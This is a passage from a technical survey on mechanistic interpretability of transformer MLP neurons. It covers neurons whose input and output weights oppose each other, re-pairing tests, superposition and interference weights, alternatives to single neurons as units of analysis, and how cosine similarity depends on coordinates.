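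*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) measured the input-output cosine of each neuron and found that almost all neurons that are active very often have nearly opposite input and output weights. The paper didn't explain this, but a GELU neuron that is almost always active is close to linear, so one with opposed weights should shrink one direction of the residual stream roughly in proportion to how strongly that direction is present. The cosines stayed between about −0.8 and 0.8, and even at −0.8, 36% of the squared length of the output weights is perpendicular to the input weights, so these neurons also write something other than a reversed copy of what they read.

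In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) report the largest counts for ungated models. They trained GELU models of three sizes and computed, for each neuron, the direction in the stream that most increases its activation, averaged over a sample of tokens. They call a neuron opposed if its output weights have a negative dot product with this direction. In the three medium models (405 million parameters), 83.2% of neurons were opposed, compared with half at initialisation. Among the 16 strongest pairs in each layer, 98.5% were opposed.

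The 83.2% figure includes every neuron whose output opposes its input, however weakly. Half of each layer's total squared dot product came from only 133 to 471 of its 4,096 neurons, so many of the others hardly oppose their input. The share also depends on the sample of tokens, and elsewhere the paper gives it as about 95% for the same models. In about seven out of ten neurons, the output counteracted the neuron's own input direction and also reached neurons in later layers, with little direct effect on the next token, so most opposed neurons do more than erase their input.

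Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons of 12 gated models by two cosines, counting a cosine as clearly different from zero only if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

| Up-projection and output | Gate aligned with output (either sign) | Gate not aligned with output |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

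In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons fell into one of the first five classes, as did about half of those in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons, which strengthen a direction when the gate detects a different one. In all 12 models, the median cosine between up-projection and output weights was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last layers. According to Oh and colleagues, Gerstner and others have since sorted gated neurons into strengthening and weakening ones in *Weakening neurons* (2026), using mismatched pairs of input and output weights as the baseline.

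These results seem to contradict those for ungated models, where opposition is more common through most of the network and the strongest pairs strengthen their input only in the last layers. Both groups studied OLMo-1B, a gated model, and Oh and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the gate. In OLMo-1B's first layer, 0.5% of neurons are opposed when the up-projection is compared with the output weights, but 99.5% are when the averaged direction is used instead. Most gates there are closed on most tokens, which makes the average gate value negative and reverses the sign. When Oh and colleagues left out the contributions from tokens with a negative gate, the two measures agreed on the sign for 90% to 92% of neurons in every gated model they tested.

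Both descriptions can be correct, because a neuron may strengthen a direction on the few tokens where its gate is wide open and weaken it slightly on all the others. The weights with an open gate show what the neuron does when it is strongly active, but they can give the wrong sign for its average effect. The choice matters less in ungated models. The two measures agreed on the sign for 96% to 99% of neurons in the small and medium GELU models. They agreed less often in GPT-2 small, where many neurons are often in the range where GELU slopes downwards.

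### The re-pairing test

A layer could contain many opposed pairs even if training hadn't matched specific input weights with specific output weights. If all the input weights pointed partly along some direction and all the output weights pointed partly against it, random pairs would be opposed too. Oh and colleagues test for this by keeping the same vectors but shuffling which output weights belong to which neuron.

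Let $u_h$ be the direction that most increases neuron $h$'s activation at a given token and $v_h$ its output weights. A small change in the stream then changes the layer's output by the matrix $J$ times that change, and a shuffle $\pi$ gives a different matrix:

$$J = \sum_h v_h u_h^\top, \qquad J_\pi = \sum_h v_{\pi(h)} u_h^\top$$

The test statistic is the cosine between $J$ and its own transpose,

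$$C(J) = \frac{\langle J, J^\top \rangle}{\|J\|_F^2}$$

where the numerator multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. For a layer with a single neuron, this is the squared cosine between $u_h$ and $v_h$. The researchers compare $C(J)$ with its values for 999 shuffles. The shuffles preserve every vector's length and whatever directions each set prefers, so neither can explain a difference.

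Every trained model scored higher than all of its shuffles, while untrained models scored within the range of theirs. Combining the input weights of one training run with the output weights of another gave results close to chance. Shuffling only among neurons with similar activity and output length preserved 99% of the difference, which largely rules out the possibility that training only matches highly active neurons with long output weights.

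Because the statistic squares the cosine, it detects pairing but not whether the paired vectors are opposed. The sum of the dot products $u_h \cdot v_h$ keeps the sign. In the medium models, this sum was negative and, relative to the size of the symmetric part of $J$, lower than in all 60 shuffles used for that comparison. In small models trained on text with its tokens in random order, the pairing was still stronger than in every shuffle, but the strongly opposed pairs did not form.

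A model may learn a pairing that it does not depend on. Oh and colleagues also shuffled the output weights while training their smallest models, then continued training. The output weights moved back towards those originally paired with the same input weights, but reached cosines of only 0.2 to 0.6 with them. For the three earliest of the four shuffles, the loss still returned to within 0.004 of its normal value. Different pairings can therefore work equally well, and the paper does not establish why training tends to produce opposed ones.

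The same shuffle can be adapted to a probe. For an ungated layer, compute

$$T = \sum_i (w_{\text{in},i} \cdot p)(w_{\text{out},i} \cdot p)$$

and compare it with its values after shuffling the output weights among the neurons. A $T$ far below the shuffled values means that the neurons reading the probe direction tend to write against it, more than the two sets' separate preferences for that direction would produce. For a gated layer, $w_{\text{up}}$ takes the place of $w_{\text{in}}$, and the result applies only while the gates are open.

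### What to report for a gated neuron

Telling whether a neuron strengthens or weakens the feature requires the signed cosines of its gate, up-projection and output weights with the probe. Reversing the signs of both the up-projection and the output weights leaves the neuron's output unchanged, so it helps to fix a convention, such as reversing both whenever the up-projection's cosine is negative. Then, when the gate is open, a neuron with a positive output cosine strengthens the feature and one with a negative output cosine weakens it, to the extent that the up-projection responds to the feature. The reversal doesn't affect the gate's cosine. For example, a neuron with gate, up-projection and output cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.4 detects the feature with both input vectors and weakens it. A neuron with cosines of 0, 0.5 and −0.4 weakens the feature only when the gate detects something else.

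The activations should come from ordinary text, with tokens sorted by the signs of the gate and the up-projection. For each of the four combinations, one can report the share of tokens and the average contribution to the readout, $a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot p)$. With only a single average, one could miss a neuron like the one for "again". The four toxicity groups, for example, combined the output alignment with the average activation, which gives the direction of a neuron's push but not whether it was responding to toxicity. Kearney plotted how strongly the stream pointed along a neuron's input weights before and after adding the neuron's output. With a probe direction in place of the input weights, the same plot would show directly whether the neuron weakens the feature, and on which inputs.

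## Overlap caused by superposition

The signs of a neuron's weights show which way it pushes a feature only if its overlap with the probe has a function. Because of superposition, a neuron that reads one feature can also align with probes for others. Superposition can hide relevant neurons too, because a model can write a feature with so many neurons that none aligns noticeably with the probe.

### A neuron that matches the wrong probe

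Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress rarely active features into fewer dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. For three equally important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The feature directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are then 120 degrees apart, and any two have a cosine of −0.5. If the features have values $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, a ReLU neuron with input weights $f_1$ has the activation

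$$a = \text{ReLU}\!\left(s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_3\right)$$

| Features present (value 1) | Neuron's input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | −0.5 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

The neuron reads the first feature perfectly as long as only one feature is present at a time. But its cosine with a probe for the second feature is −0.5. The feature direction would give the same cosine, because it coincides with the probe here if the features are independent and equally variable. Someone who ranks neurons by absolute cosine could easily conclude that the second feature is meant to inhibit this neuron. The second feature does inhibit the neuron in the third row, but this is an error that makes the network perform worse.

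Interference can even produce a cosine of −1. Under a wide range of conditions, the toy networks stored features in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues explain that a ReLU removes negative interference completely when only one feature is active, so negative interference increases the network's loss much less than positive interference does. For an ungated neuron, a strongly negative read alignment is therefore weaker evidence of a function than an equally strong positive one.

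Opposite pairs also cause linear probe scores to understate how well a feature can be recovered. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two yes-or-no features that share one dimension. The best linear probe for either feature explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. If each is present 5% of the time, a ReLU on the same dimension explains 95%. A researcher who dismissed the feature because of its low probe score would miss a neuron that tracks it closely.

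### A hundred weak matches

Nanda distinguishes superposition in the residual stream from superposition across neurons, where an MLP layer computes more features than it has neurons. Superposition in the residual stream mainly causes false positives, as in the triangle, whereas superposition across neurons mainly causes false negatives, because each feature is spread over several neurons and each neuron contributes to several features.

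Suppose that 100 equally active neurons have output weights of length 1, each with a cosine of 0.1 to the probe direction $p$, and that the rest of each vector is perpendicular to $p$ and to the rest of the others. For $n$ neurons with cosine $c$, the sum of their outputs has a cosine with $p$ of

$$\frac{nc}{\sqrt{n^2c^2 + n(1-c^2)}}$$

With $n = 100$ and $c = 0.1$, this is 0.71. The parts along $p$ add up to a length of 10, and the perpendicular parts add up to nearly the same length, although each neuron's perpendicular part is about ten times longer than its part along $p$. Together the neurons write the feature quite well, but none of them stands out. In GPT-2 medium, random weights alone would give about 70 neurons a cosine above 0.1, and the highest would be about 0.13.

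A single neuron with a cosine of 0.1 is easier to notice in a wider model, but neurons with smaller cosines can still combine to align with the probe direction. If each neuron has a cosine of $c$, about $1/c^2$ of them together reach a cosine of 0.71. In Llama-2-7B, 1,000 neurons with a cosine of 0.03 would together reach 0.69, but they would be hard to pick out because nearly 10,000 neurons would exceed 0.03 even with random weights. The toxicity results suggest that an effect can be spread across many neurons in this way, since most of the effect of preference training did not go through the best-aligned neurons.

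The neurons must also be active together when the feature is present, which can't be determined from their weights alone. Any large set of neurons includes many with small positive cosines, and most of these may have nothing to do with the feature. It is better to calculate how much each neuron adds to the difference in the readout between inputs with and without the feature, then count how many neurons it takes to account for, say, 90% of that difference. If it takes thousands, a list of the best matches is a poor description of how the model writes the feature.

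On the input side, sharing makes a genuine match look weaker. A neuron that reads four perpendicular feature directions equally has a cosine of only 0.5 with each. In toy networks that computed absolute values, Elhage and colleagues found many neurons with one main feature and several minor ones with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature, so looking only at its top examples would hide the others. (A neuron that responds to several features isn't proof of superposition, however. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the feature directions don't overlap.)

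### Useful and accidental overlap

In Othello-GPT, the "A4 is blank" direction overlaps with the move direction for A4. This overlap is useful because only blank squares are legal moves. Nanda asked how to tell useful overlap from interference, and left the question open. The cosine can be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires information beyond the two vectors.

Checking the other squares can help show whether the overlap for A4 is accidental. The rule that makes this overlap useful holds for all 60 playable squares, so each "blank" direction should overlap much more with the move direction for its own square than with those for other squares. Accidental overlap would be unlikely to follow this pattern.

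Another option is to train the model again with a different random seed. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) compared two training runs of a toy model that differed only in their seed. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights were independent between runs. For Othello-GPT, one could compare the cosine between the "blank" probe and the move direction in two separately trained models. The cosines would be comparable even though the models have different axes, because each is computed within a single model.

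Overlap that recurs across training runs is unlikely to be an accident, but the model still may not use one feature to compute the other. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. The directions for the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed the same way as "December". This overlap helps the network reconstruct "Christmas" when both words are present, and if all the months are present, their effects on "Christmas" cancel. Prieto and colleagues call such helpful overlap constructive interference. It was more common when the compression was severe or when training penalised large weights. Because it results from which words occur together, it should reappear in other training runs.

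A neuron with input weights along "Christmas" would therefore align with a probe for "December", and the overlap might improve the model's predictions on average. Calling the neuron a December neuron would still be wrong. Testing it on passages that mention December but are unrelated to Christmas would show the difference.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which concepts overlap because they are related. In its example, features for the objects in a hand game overlap with one another, and so do features for coins, but the two groups don't overlap.

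### Interference weights

Researchers at Anthropic have studied accidental overlap most directly, using what they call virtual weights. A virtual weight is the strength of the direct connection between two components or features through the residual stream. The virtual weight between a feature that moves the stream along $f$ and a neuron with input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ is the dot product $w_{\text{in}} \cdot f$. Results about virtual weights therefore apply fairly directly to matching features with neurons.

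Olah and colleagues give two definitions of interference weights. Under the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and those of a hypothetical larger model that doesn't have to compress its features and can set every virtual weight freely. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. These definitions can give different results. For example, compression might shrink a useful weight to half its ideal size, which would count as interference under the first definition but not the second.

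Their simplest toy model stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. To get closer to what they had seen in language models, they also trained a model to reproduce a known set of connections among 128 features while passing everything through 16 dimensions. In the second model, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

Measuring the effect of every weight on the loss takes too much compute in a large model, so they tried substitutes that need less, such as the weight's average contribution or how often the two features are active together. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the second toy model with one change, a fixed compressing matrix, and found that other methods did far better than any of these. One learns which weights to keep by training a mask on the loss. Another averages gradients over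 partly ablated versions of the model. Both identified the useful weights almost as well as testing each weight separately, so the problem seems quite tractable when the model is small and its loss is available.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and multiplied out the matrices, which gave about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. They count a virtual weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and they use two measures to decide this.

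Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output, whether for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the output with the weight and without it. For a virtual weight $w$ that connects a source with activation $s$ to the score of token $j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\, q_j(1-q_j)\right]$$

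where $q_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. A large weight can be very ineffective if its token is never plausible when the source is active. Take $s = 1$. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is about 18,000 times as much.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when one removes the weight. For the same kind of weight, it is

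$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 - q_j(1-e^{-sw})\right) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right]$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is that token and 0 otherwise. If $j$ never comes next, the second term is always zero and a positive weight makes the first term negative, so the weight can only do harm.

Turner and colleagues found such a weight. Their model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model reliably outweigh it. Sorting by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and moves "E" to second place.

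The largest weights were misleading for some features but not others. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. But a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights on Arabic script.

One feature is mainly active on line breaks in code, but its largest positive input weights come from token positions. What attention brings in from positions almost exactly cancels these inputs. The direct weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive, and the feature is activated by content that attention brings in from the surrounding code. The strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens and keep the feature mostly inactive on them. Interpreting the feature from its largest input weights would have led to the wrong conclusion that it tracks position.

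Across the whole model, low effectiveness was a good sign that a weight didn't matter. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats from 3.38 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing weights in order of size raised the loss much more. The most effective weights were all helpful, and at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in a sample of 1,111.

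In between, helpful and harmful weights were mixed and couldn't be separated by effectiveness. They could in principle be separated by helpfulness, but most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding whether a weight helped on average took up to a billion tokens of text. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is more than the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues can show that particular large weights are useless, but removing the useless weights doesn't leave a model simple enough to read. They think the remaining problem is the choice of units.

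### Checking a matched neuron

A cosine similarity between a probe and a neuron needs the same two checks. The first is whether the feature and the neuron are active together on ordinary text. Anthropic researchers found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active at the same time. A neuron that aligns with a probe for legal language but is active only in cooking recipes probably has this kind of unused connection to the feature.

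The second check is the effect on the loss. An obvious way to measure it is to remove the part of the neuron's input weights that lies along the probe direction, replacing $w_{\text{in}}$ with $w_{\text{in}} - (w_{\text{in}} \cdot p)\,p$. But this can go wrong when features overlap. In the triangle, removing the second feature's direction from the neuron that reads the first has these effects:

| Features present | Activation before | Activation after | Correct value |
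|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The edit makes the neuron worse when the first feature is present alone and better when both are present. If the features are rare, the first appears alone much more often than with the second, so the average loss would probably rise. The overlap with the second feature, which is the probed one, would then seem helpful, although it is pure interference. Measuring the loss separately on inputs with and without the probed feature avoids this mistake. If the edit raises the loss only where the probed feature is absent, the neuron wasn't using that feature. The problem is less serious when the cosine $c$ is small, because the edit weakens the neuron's response to its own feature by only a fraction $c^2$, or 4% at a cosine of 0.2.

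Removing the feature from the stream is cleaner than changing the weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) defines both reading and writing by removal. A weight component reads a feature to the extent that removing the feature changes how much the model uses the component, and writes a feature to the extent that removing the component changes the feature's activation. In the triangle, removing the second feature when both are present raises the neuron's activation from 0.5 to the correct value of 1, which confirms that the second feature has a harmful effect on the neuron.

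Neither check is conclusive. If the model has a backup for what the neuron does, removing a useful connection may not change the loss. A connection that never matters on ordinary text may also matter on unusual inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors). Someone studying how a model fails under attack may therefore care about interference as much as about the intended connections.

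### When a large cosine rules out interference

One might reply that these checks are unnecessary for the best matches, because interference should be small and patternless while functional alignment is large. For randomly placed features in a wide model, this is right. Packing $N$ features into $d$ dimensions forces at least one pair to have an absolute cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}$$

or more, a result known as the Welch bound. For three features in two dimensions, this is 0.5, so the triangle is as good as possible. For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, it is only 0.015. Even if a model placed a million features in those dimensions at random, only about four would be expected to have a cosine above 0.07 with a given probe. A cosine of 0.5 in such a model needs another explanation.

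Trained networks don't place features at random, though. When Olah and colleagues trained their simple toy model for longer, the interference weights became more structured, though they still differed between runs. Another of their toy models had two sets of features that were never active at the same time. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them and included very large negative values, presumably because overlap does no harm when features never occur together. Related features can also overlap strongly, as "December" and "Christmas" do. So the reply works best for unrelated features that sometimes occur together, and is least reliable for opposites, near-synonyms and features from completely separate contexts.

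The "utions" weight is a weaker counterexample than it seems. A virtual weight is a dot product, so it can be large when the vectors are long, even if their cosine is modest. The model is also very narrow, with only 256 dimensions. At that width, the best of 4,096 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.22 with a given vector, compared with 0.05 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Interference this large is probably less common in large models, but nobody has measured the helpfulness of their neurons in the same way.

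Even where the reply holds, it only protects against false positives. Matching can still miss a neuron that has a small cosine with the probe direction but is one of a hundred neurons that write the feature together.

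## Whether neurons and cosines are the right units

Comparing a probe with one neuron at a time can't reveal a feature that a hundred neurons write together, so neurons may be the wrong units. The cosine may also be the wrong measure, because its value depends on the coordinates of the residual stream.

### Why the neuron axes are special

Inside an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which singles out the neuron axes. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$, their outputs are $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become $(1.41, 0)$, the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The rotation changes the result, which it wouldn't do in a linear layer, so a model can't replace its neurons with rotated mixtures of them and still compute the same function. It can only reorder or rescale them, for example by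 doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, and neither change affects a neuron's cosine with a probe.

The residual stream has no preferred axes in principle, but training can favour some anyway. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales the update of each weight separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares fitting a matrix in the original coordinates and in rotated ones. Plain gradient descent gave the same result in both, up to rounding error, while Adam's result changed by about a third of the matrix's size.

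This may be why a few entries of the residual stream often have extremely large values. *S2D* (2026) cites experiments in which rotating the training basis made these outliers disappear without harming the model. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), zeroing them in a finished model lowers its performance, so they carry information. But that information doesn't need to be concentrated in a few entries. Outliers can mislead a search, because two vectors with a large value in the same entry may have a high cosine even if they have little else in common.

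Special axes don't guarantee one feature per neuron, even without superposition. A layer can compute the absolute value of a feature $s$ as $\text{ReLU}(s) + \text{ReLU}(-s)$, using two neurons with the same output weights. A probe for $|s|$ would match the output weights of both, but each neuron is active for only one sign of $s$.

### Evidence for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how few units Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. They ranked units by their estimated effect, kept the top ones, and replaced the others with their average activations. The model needed about 100 times fewer units when they were neurons than when they were entries of the MLP layers' outputs. Each layer's output is a linear function of its neurons' activations, so the difference probably comes from the choice of axes.

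With a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total, were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. About as many sparse autoencoder features were needed. But 200 neurons is still a lot if one hopes to find a single neuron that matches a probe for grammatical number (singular or plural).

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* provides a different kind of evidence for using neurons as units. Only a minority of transcoder units match a single neuron, but these are active much more often than the rest. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, they make up 5.9% of units but 57.9% of all unit activations in the smallest model, and 37.1% of units but 82.8% of activations in the largest. They also account for nearly all of the transcoder's resemblance to the original layer. The paper measures this resemblance as the cosine between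 matrices that describe how the transcoder and the layer respond to small changes in their input. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder and the neuron-matching units alone both scored about 0.3, while the other units alone scored about 0.05.

The neuron-matching units were also more reproducible. When the researchers retrained a 32,000-unit transcoder from a different random seed, about 9,800 units reappeared, and 7,600 of these matched neurons. With a million units, 22,000 reappeared, and 10,500 of these matched neurons. In one of two training setups, the units that matched no neuron had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions. If a probe matches such a unit, the match may partly reflect the unit's random initialization rather than its training.

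However, the starting point also affects how many of the transcoder's units match neurons. When the researchers started each unit at a neuron's direction, 92% of units ended with input weights that had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron's, compared with 11% after a random start. The transcoder reached the same loss as it did after a random start, but faster.

The paper also reports a causal test. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Transcoder units matching these neurons had strong effects, and ablating their contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

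### Features that no single neuron matches

The evidence for neurons is much weaker in early layers, where the share of activations from neuron-matching units is close to zero in the models the paper plots by layer. Neurons also do badly on very specific features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the neuron and the transcoder unit whose activations best indicated the phrase. The phrase appeared in the transcoder unit's top-activating text 75.6% of the time, but almost never in the neuron's. Yet the neurons' activations still separated texts with the phrase from texts without it, scoring 0.988 out of 1 on average. So a neuron can track a feature closely on a test set while responding most strongly to something else.

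Models with more neurons may do better. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons passed the phrase test 20.1% of the time.

How strongly a neuron is active also matters. In an automated test of whether a unit's examples belong together, neurons did about as well as transcoder units on their strongest activations but clearly worse on examples from their full range. Weaker activations often formed several clusters. For instance, when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active, but each also responded to unrelated things. Some transcoder units combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. A probe for "red" would partially match each of the three neurons, and a researcher might wrongly dismiss all three.

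### Alternatives to single neurons

Each alternative unit has its own vectors to compare with a probe or a feature direction.

| Unit | For reading | For writing |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | Those of an input matrix, on the stream side | Those of an output matrix, on the stream side |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
| Group of neurons with weights $z$ | $f_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}} z$ | $f_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}}^\top z$ |
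| Parameter subcomponent | Its input vector, in a matrix that reads the stream | Its output vector, in a matrix that writes to it |
| Neuron in a weight-sparse model | The few entries it reads | The few entries it writes |

Singular vectors require no training, but they are always perpendicular, while features in superposition are not. Suppose a matrix reads two features equally strongly and their directions are 60 degrees apart. Its singular vectors then point along the sum and the difference of the two directions, so a perfect probe for either feature matches neither singular vector (the cosines are 0.87 and 0.5). In an MLP, singular vectors also mix neurons that the nonlinear function treats separately. They make more sense for OV matrices, where no nonlinear function comes between reading and writing. *Weights Read and Write Features* describes the interpretability of early studies that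 used singular vectors as limited.

**Sparse autoencoder features** can overlap, and there can be more of them than dimensions. Liu and Deng show that the common practice of describing a feature by its decoder vector alone can miss its function. In Llama-3.1-8B, few early-layer features had decoder vectors that promoted a coherent set of words, while over half did in the last layer. Encoder vectors matched coherent sets of input words mostly in early layers. A reading probe should therefore be compared with encoders. The main drawback is that these vectors belong to an auxiliary network, so a match shows that the direction is useful for reconstructing activations but doesn't establish that any component of the model computes it.

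Using **groups of neurons** as the units keeps the model's own weights. In the formulas above, $z$ then has one entry per neuron, the columns of $W_{\text{in}}$ are the neurons' input weights, and the rows of $W_{\text{out}}$ are their output weights. If the activations are proportional to $z$, the layer writes exactly along $f_{\text{out}}$. The vector $f_{\text{in}}$ is only an approximation, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function before the group's outputs are added. The choice of $z$ must not depend on the probe, because with so many neurons some $z$ will reproduce almost any direction.

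Matrix factorisation can find groups from activations alone, by approximating many activation vectors as sums of a few shared patterns. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) removed such patterns from MLP weights to make Gemma-2-2B-it forget topics such as Harry Potter. Afterwards, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about those topics was 43.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. When they also edited the token embeddings, accuracy was 37.7% on those topics and higher on related ones (77.8% against 69.9%). The embeddings also write to the residual stream, so a search limited to neurons can miss part of a concept.

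**Parameter decomposition** learns units from the weights themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

where the piece $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can handle superposition. Training looks for pieces such that only a few matter for any given input, and the model's output barely changes when one removes any combination of the others, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. In attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads, so one piece could match a probe that no single head matches.

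Bushnaq and colleagues have so far applied the method to a language model with only four layers and 67 million parameters. *Weights Read and Write Features* scales a related method to Qwen-3-8B by linking each piece to an activation feature. To test whether a piece's examples belong together, a language model had to pick out the intruder in a set of five. On one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, the language model found the intruder 62% of the time for the new method and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, for Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The low score may not reflect a general failure, because the older method relies on a training signal from the model's final output and was designed to decompose a whole model.

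**Weight-sparse models** avoid the problem by being simpler to begin with. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code with as few as one in 1,000 weights nonzero. The parts needed for a simple task were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. For example, to close a string with the right quotation mark, one model uses one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double ones.

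Sparsity also gives the residual stream special axes, since rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero. A probe in such a model could match a single entry of the stream. But Gao and colleagues consider these models too inefficient to reach the frontier, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones are preliminary.

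### Stretching the residual stream

Every comparison in the table above usually ends with a cosine, and a cosine depends on coordinates. Suppose we replace every stream vector $x$ with $Dx$, where $D$ is an invertible matrix. The vectors that move the stream must change in the same way, while those that read from it must change in the opposite way to give the same readings:

$$f' = Df, \quad w_{\text{out}}' = D\,w_{\text{out}}, \quad p' = D^{-\top}p, \quad w_{\text{in}}' = D^{-\top}w_{\text{in}}$$

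where $D^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $D$. When we pair a reading vector with a moving one, $D$ cancels:

$$p' \cdot w_{\text{out}}' = p^\top D^{-1} D\, w_{\text{out}} = p \cdot w_{\text{out}}, \qquad f' \cdot w_{\text{in}}' = f \cdot w_{\text{in}}$$

When we pair two vectors of the same kind, it doesn't:

$$p' \cdot w_{\text{in}}' = p^\top (D^\top D)^{-1} w_{\text{in}}, \qquad f' \cdot w_{\text{out}}' = f^\top D^\top D\, w_{\text{out}}$$

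For example, let $p = f = (1, 1)$ and $w_{\text{in}} = w_{\text{out}} = (1, 0)$. All four dot products are then 1 and all four cosines are 0.71. Doubling the first axis of the stream gives these values:

| Pair | New dot product | New cosine |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | 1 | 0.45 |
| $f$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ | 1 | 0.89 |
| $p$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| $f$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | 4 | 0.89 |

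The cosines in the first two rows change because the lengths do, but their signs can't change, and a cosine of 0 stays 0. In the last two pairs, the sign can change and a cosine of 0 can become nonzero. For example, input weights of $(1, -1)$ start perpendicular to the probe $(1, 1)$, but doubling the first axis gives a cosine of −0.6, and halving that axis instead gives 0.6.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such changes to the last hidden layer of two small image classifiers and adjusted the weights to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. The vectors' lists of ten nearest neighbours overlapped with the original lists by only about 72%.

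The choice of coordinates affects some earlier methods more than others. It doesn't affect direct attribution, which uses $a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot p)$, a product that is the same in any coordinates. It does affect ranking output weights by cosine, because cosine divides by their length, which depends on the coordinates. It also affects ablating a probe direction by subtracting $(p \cdot x)\,p$, because this uses $p$ both to read the stream and to change it. Subtracting $(p \cdot x)\,f/(p \cdot f)$ instead sets the readout to zero in the same way in any coordinates.

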